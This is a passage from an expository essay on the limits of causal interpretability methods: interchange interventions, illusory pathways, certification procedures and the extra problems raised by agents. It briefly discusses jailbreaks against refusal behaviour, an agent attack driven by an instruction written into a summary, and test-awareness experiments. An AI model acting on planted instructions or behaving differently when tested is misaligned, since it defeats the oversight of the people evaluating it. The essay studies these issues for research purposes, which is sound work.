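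Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and coauthors showed in 2024 that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a parallel pathway rather than the feature under study, and called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu and coauthors replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. In the three-unit network, the swap controls the output, which may be enough for an engineer who wants to steer the network, but it is misleading as an account of what the network normally does with $x$.

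Two further tests would expose the problem here. The first is to set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero. The network still answers correctly, so it doesn't need them to produce the right answer. The second is to check whether the activations after a swap resemble those on real inputs. The value 0.5 for $h_2$ doesn't resemble the values it takes on real inputs.

Interchange interventions rule out values that no input produces, such as (5,5) in the XNOR network. But values that are each realistic can still form a combination that no input produces. In the three-unit network, some inputs produce a sum of 1 and others a difference of 0, but none produces both. In the proof of Theorem 1, every swap between two different inputs creates a combination of this kind. The network's response to such an activation may have little to do with how it handles real inputs.

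*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can find false pathways of this sort in trained models. Such a map can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable the investigator is looking for. In one task, more flexible linear maps raised the risk of finding a false pathway in which the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural. But investigators who use only rotations can miss real variables, because rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

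### One network, several explanations

A perfect score also doesn't rule out other explanations that score perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and coauthors, showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that a single algorithm can match different parts of it. In the small examples above, the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ fits the claim that it computes the answer directly and, with a different map, the claim that it compares the pairs first. In the three-unit network, an investigator can map $x$ either to $h_3$ or to the sum of the other two units. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the map between a given network and a given high-level model isn't unique.

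Some of this freedom is harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Two networks trained separately may use different coordinates within a block, and the question is whether setting the block still means the same thing. They prove that a change of representation $T$ is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on the blocks exactly when

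$$T = \sigma \circ D$$

Here $D$ applies an invertible change of coordinates within each block, and $\sigma$ permutes the coordinates together with their concept labels. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

Replacing $D_2$ with $E$ is outside this class because $E$ mixes two variables that were separate. After the change, setting $D_1$ while keeping $E$ fixed also sets $D_2$ to a value that depends on the circuit's current state, so it is not a simple intervention on one variable in the original circuit.

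The result gives investigators a reason to intervene on whole blocks rather than name the coordinates inside them. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between separately trained networks and roughly preserved their effects. But the theorem assumes a high-level model that already fits the blocks, so it can't show whether the original blocks were the right ones.

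### From "changes refusal" to "the refusal mechanism"

Researchers can run an experiment well and still overstate what it shows. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these refusals.

| Evidence | What it supports | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
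| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, and changing it will stop new jailbreaks |
| On one successful jailbreak, a certain change to the activations would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the experiments behind them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how the researchers interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

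Changing a part can change the behaviour even when the behaviour does not depend on that part, a distinction that is commonly missed. In the three-unit network, swapping the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ controls the answer, but removing both units has no effect. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the effect of removing a part as well as restoring it. Removal tests can still miss a part that the network normally uses, because a backup may take over when that part is missing.

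The counterfactual in the third row of the table may be easier to check than Joshi and colleagues suggest. With fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no random sampling, anyone with access to the network can rerun the prompt with the activations changed. It is harder to show that the change corresponds to something like "the model recognised the danger", because that depends on the map.

### What a certificate covers

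Two methods from 2026 offer guarantees about internal checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents one of them. Researchers often look at their results during an experiment and stop when the score is high enough, which makes ordinary margins of error too optimistic. Asiaee's method gives ranges that stay valid whenever the researcher stops. It also lets the researcher concentrate on likely failures, then corrects the average for that uneven sampling.

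The method requires researchers to state which inputs and swaps the score covers, and this choice can matter a great deal. Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits, cut one layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways, and measured how often each smaller network agreed with the original after matching swaps.

| How the layer was reduced | Each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped | Each unit has a 50% chance |
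|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 99% | 69% |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98% | 56% |
| Removing units at random | 95% | 52% |

With mild swaps, all three reduced networks were certified as having at least 90% agreement. Certifying the best one took 64 test runs, compared with 1,141 under a simpler statistical method. With severe swaps, none of the three came close to being certified at 90%.

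Ranges of this kind would also help with small experiments. In the study of characters' beliefs in stories, swaps in the later layers had the predicted effect in all 80 test cases. If the researchers fixed the number of cases in advance, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 96%.

Asiaee states that a certificate doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. An untrained Pythia model with a flexible map could receive one, because its score is nearly perfect. A certificate also doesn't identify a single explanation. Asiaee tested five groups of 3 to 13 attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, on GPT-2's version of the task with names. Each group restored about 96–97% of the model's preference for the right name after the prompt was corrupted, and all five received a certificate of at least 90%.

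*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing between explanations that starts with all the candidate models that fit the existing observations. At each step, the procedure runs an intervention about which the remaining candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the result wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every allowed intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate is then right about all of those interventions, including those it never ran.

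The main test used images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the network has to classify that digit as below 5 or as 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on similar new ones, but their answers were wrong under the correct rule for 26% of edits to a single digit, because they had learned to use colour. The method intervened by recolouring or replacing digits, and needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network was responding to. The certificate was correct whenever the true model was among the candidates.

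The guarantee fails if every candidate is wrong in the same way. Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks in which an internal unit had no effect, although every candidate assumed it did. The candidates agreed about this unit, so nothing in the method called for testing it. When the interventions included setting the unit, and the cost limit was high enough, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates.

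Random tests are therefore a useful addition. If a certificate is wrong about a share $\rho$ of interventions, an investigator needs about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random tests to find an error with probability $1-\beta$. For a certificate that is wrong about 5% of interventions, 60 random tests would reveal an error with 95% probability.

The networks in this study had one known unit for each digit. In a language model, researchers would first have to learn an alignment map, which brings back the problem of deciding which maps to allow.

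### What changes when the network belongs to an agent

Unlike the networks in these checks, an agent also stores information outside the network, in its transcript, its files and the tools it runs. Suppose an agent writes "these are scratch files" in its notes. An investigator who changes the corresponding activations at step 40 may see no effect because the agent rereads the note at step 41, and could wrongly conclude that the belief doesn't matter. In the replays of Mythos 5's attack, a written instruction in the summary had a large effect. A check confined to one step's activations can't show how such text will affect the agent later.

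An agent can also delegate a decision entirely to a tool. If it writes a script that deletes every file older than 30 days, the network may be inactive when the script deletes a particular file. The investigator would have to study the step at which the agent wrote the script, when the agent may have had no information about that file.

Small errors in a high-level model's predictions add up over a long run, just as chance differences do between reruns. Long runs also give investigators more places to look. A network with 80 layers and a transcript of 100,000 tokens has eight million combinations of layer and token, so some will match a hypothesis by luck. Asiaee suggests requiring stronger evidence for each candidate when there are many. Under the simplest statistical bound, each place would need about five times as many swaps, but running them in eight million places would be impractical.

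Random sampling violates the assumption in Asiaee's framework that the same input and intervention always give the same output. Suppose a swap lowers the chance that an agent deletes a folder from 90% to 60%. Deletion is still the most likely action, so a check of only the most likely action would find no effect. But if the agent decides independently about ten such folders, the chance that it deletes all of them falls from 35% to less than 1%. Investigators therefore need to compare probabilities, or record the sampling noise and reuse it.

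For most commercial agents, only the developers can run such checks, as Anthropic did in its experiments on test awareness, so other researchers can't repeat the work.

Finally, investigators may have no agreed algorithm for determining what the agent should do after each swap. If the swap copies "cautious" from another run, the agent might ask the user, make a backup or refuse. Counting all three as correct makes the test easy to pass. If 70% of the agent's actions would count as cautious without the swap, a swap that has no effect also scores 70%. Investigators can correct for this by comparing the score with the scores from swapping unrelated parts of the network, but they still have to decide what counts as cautious before they see the results.
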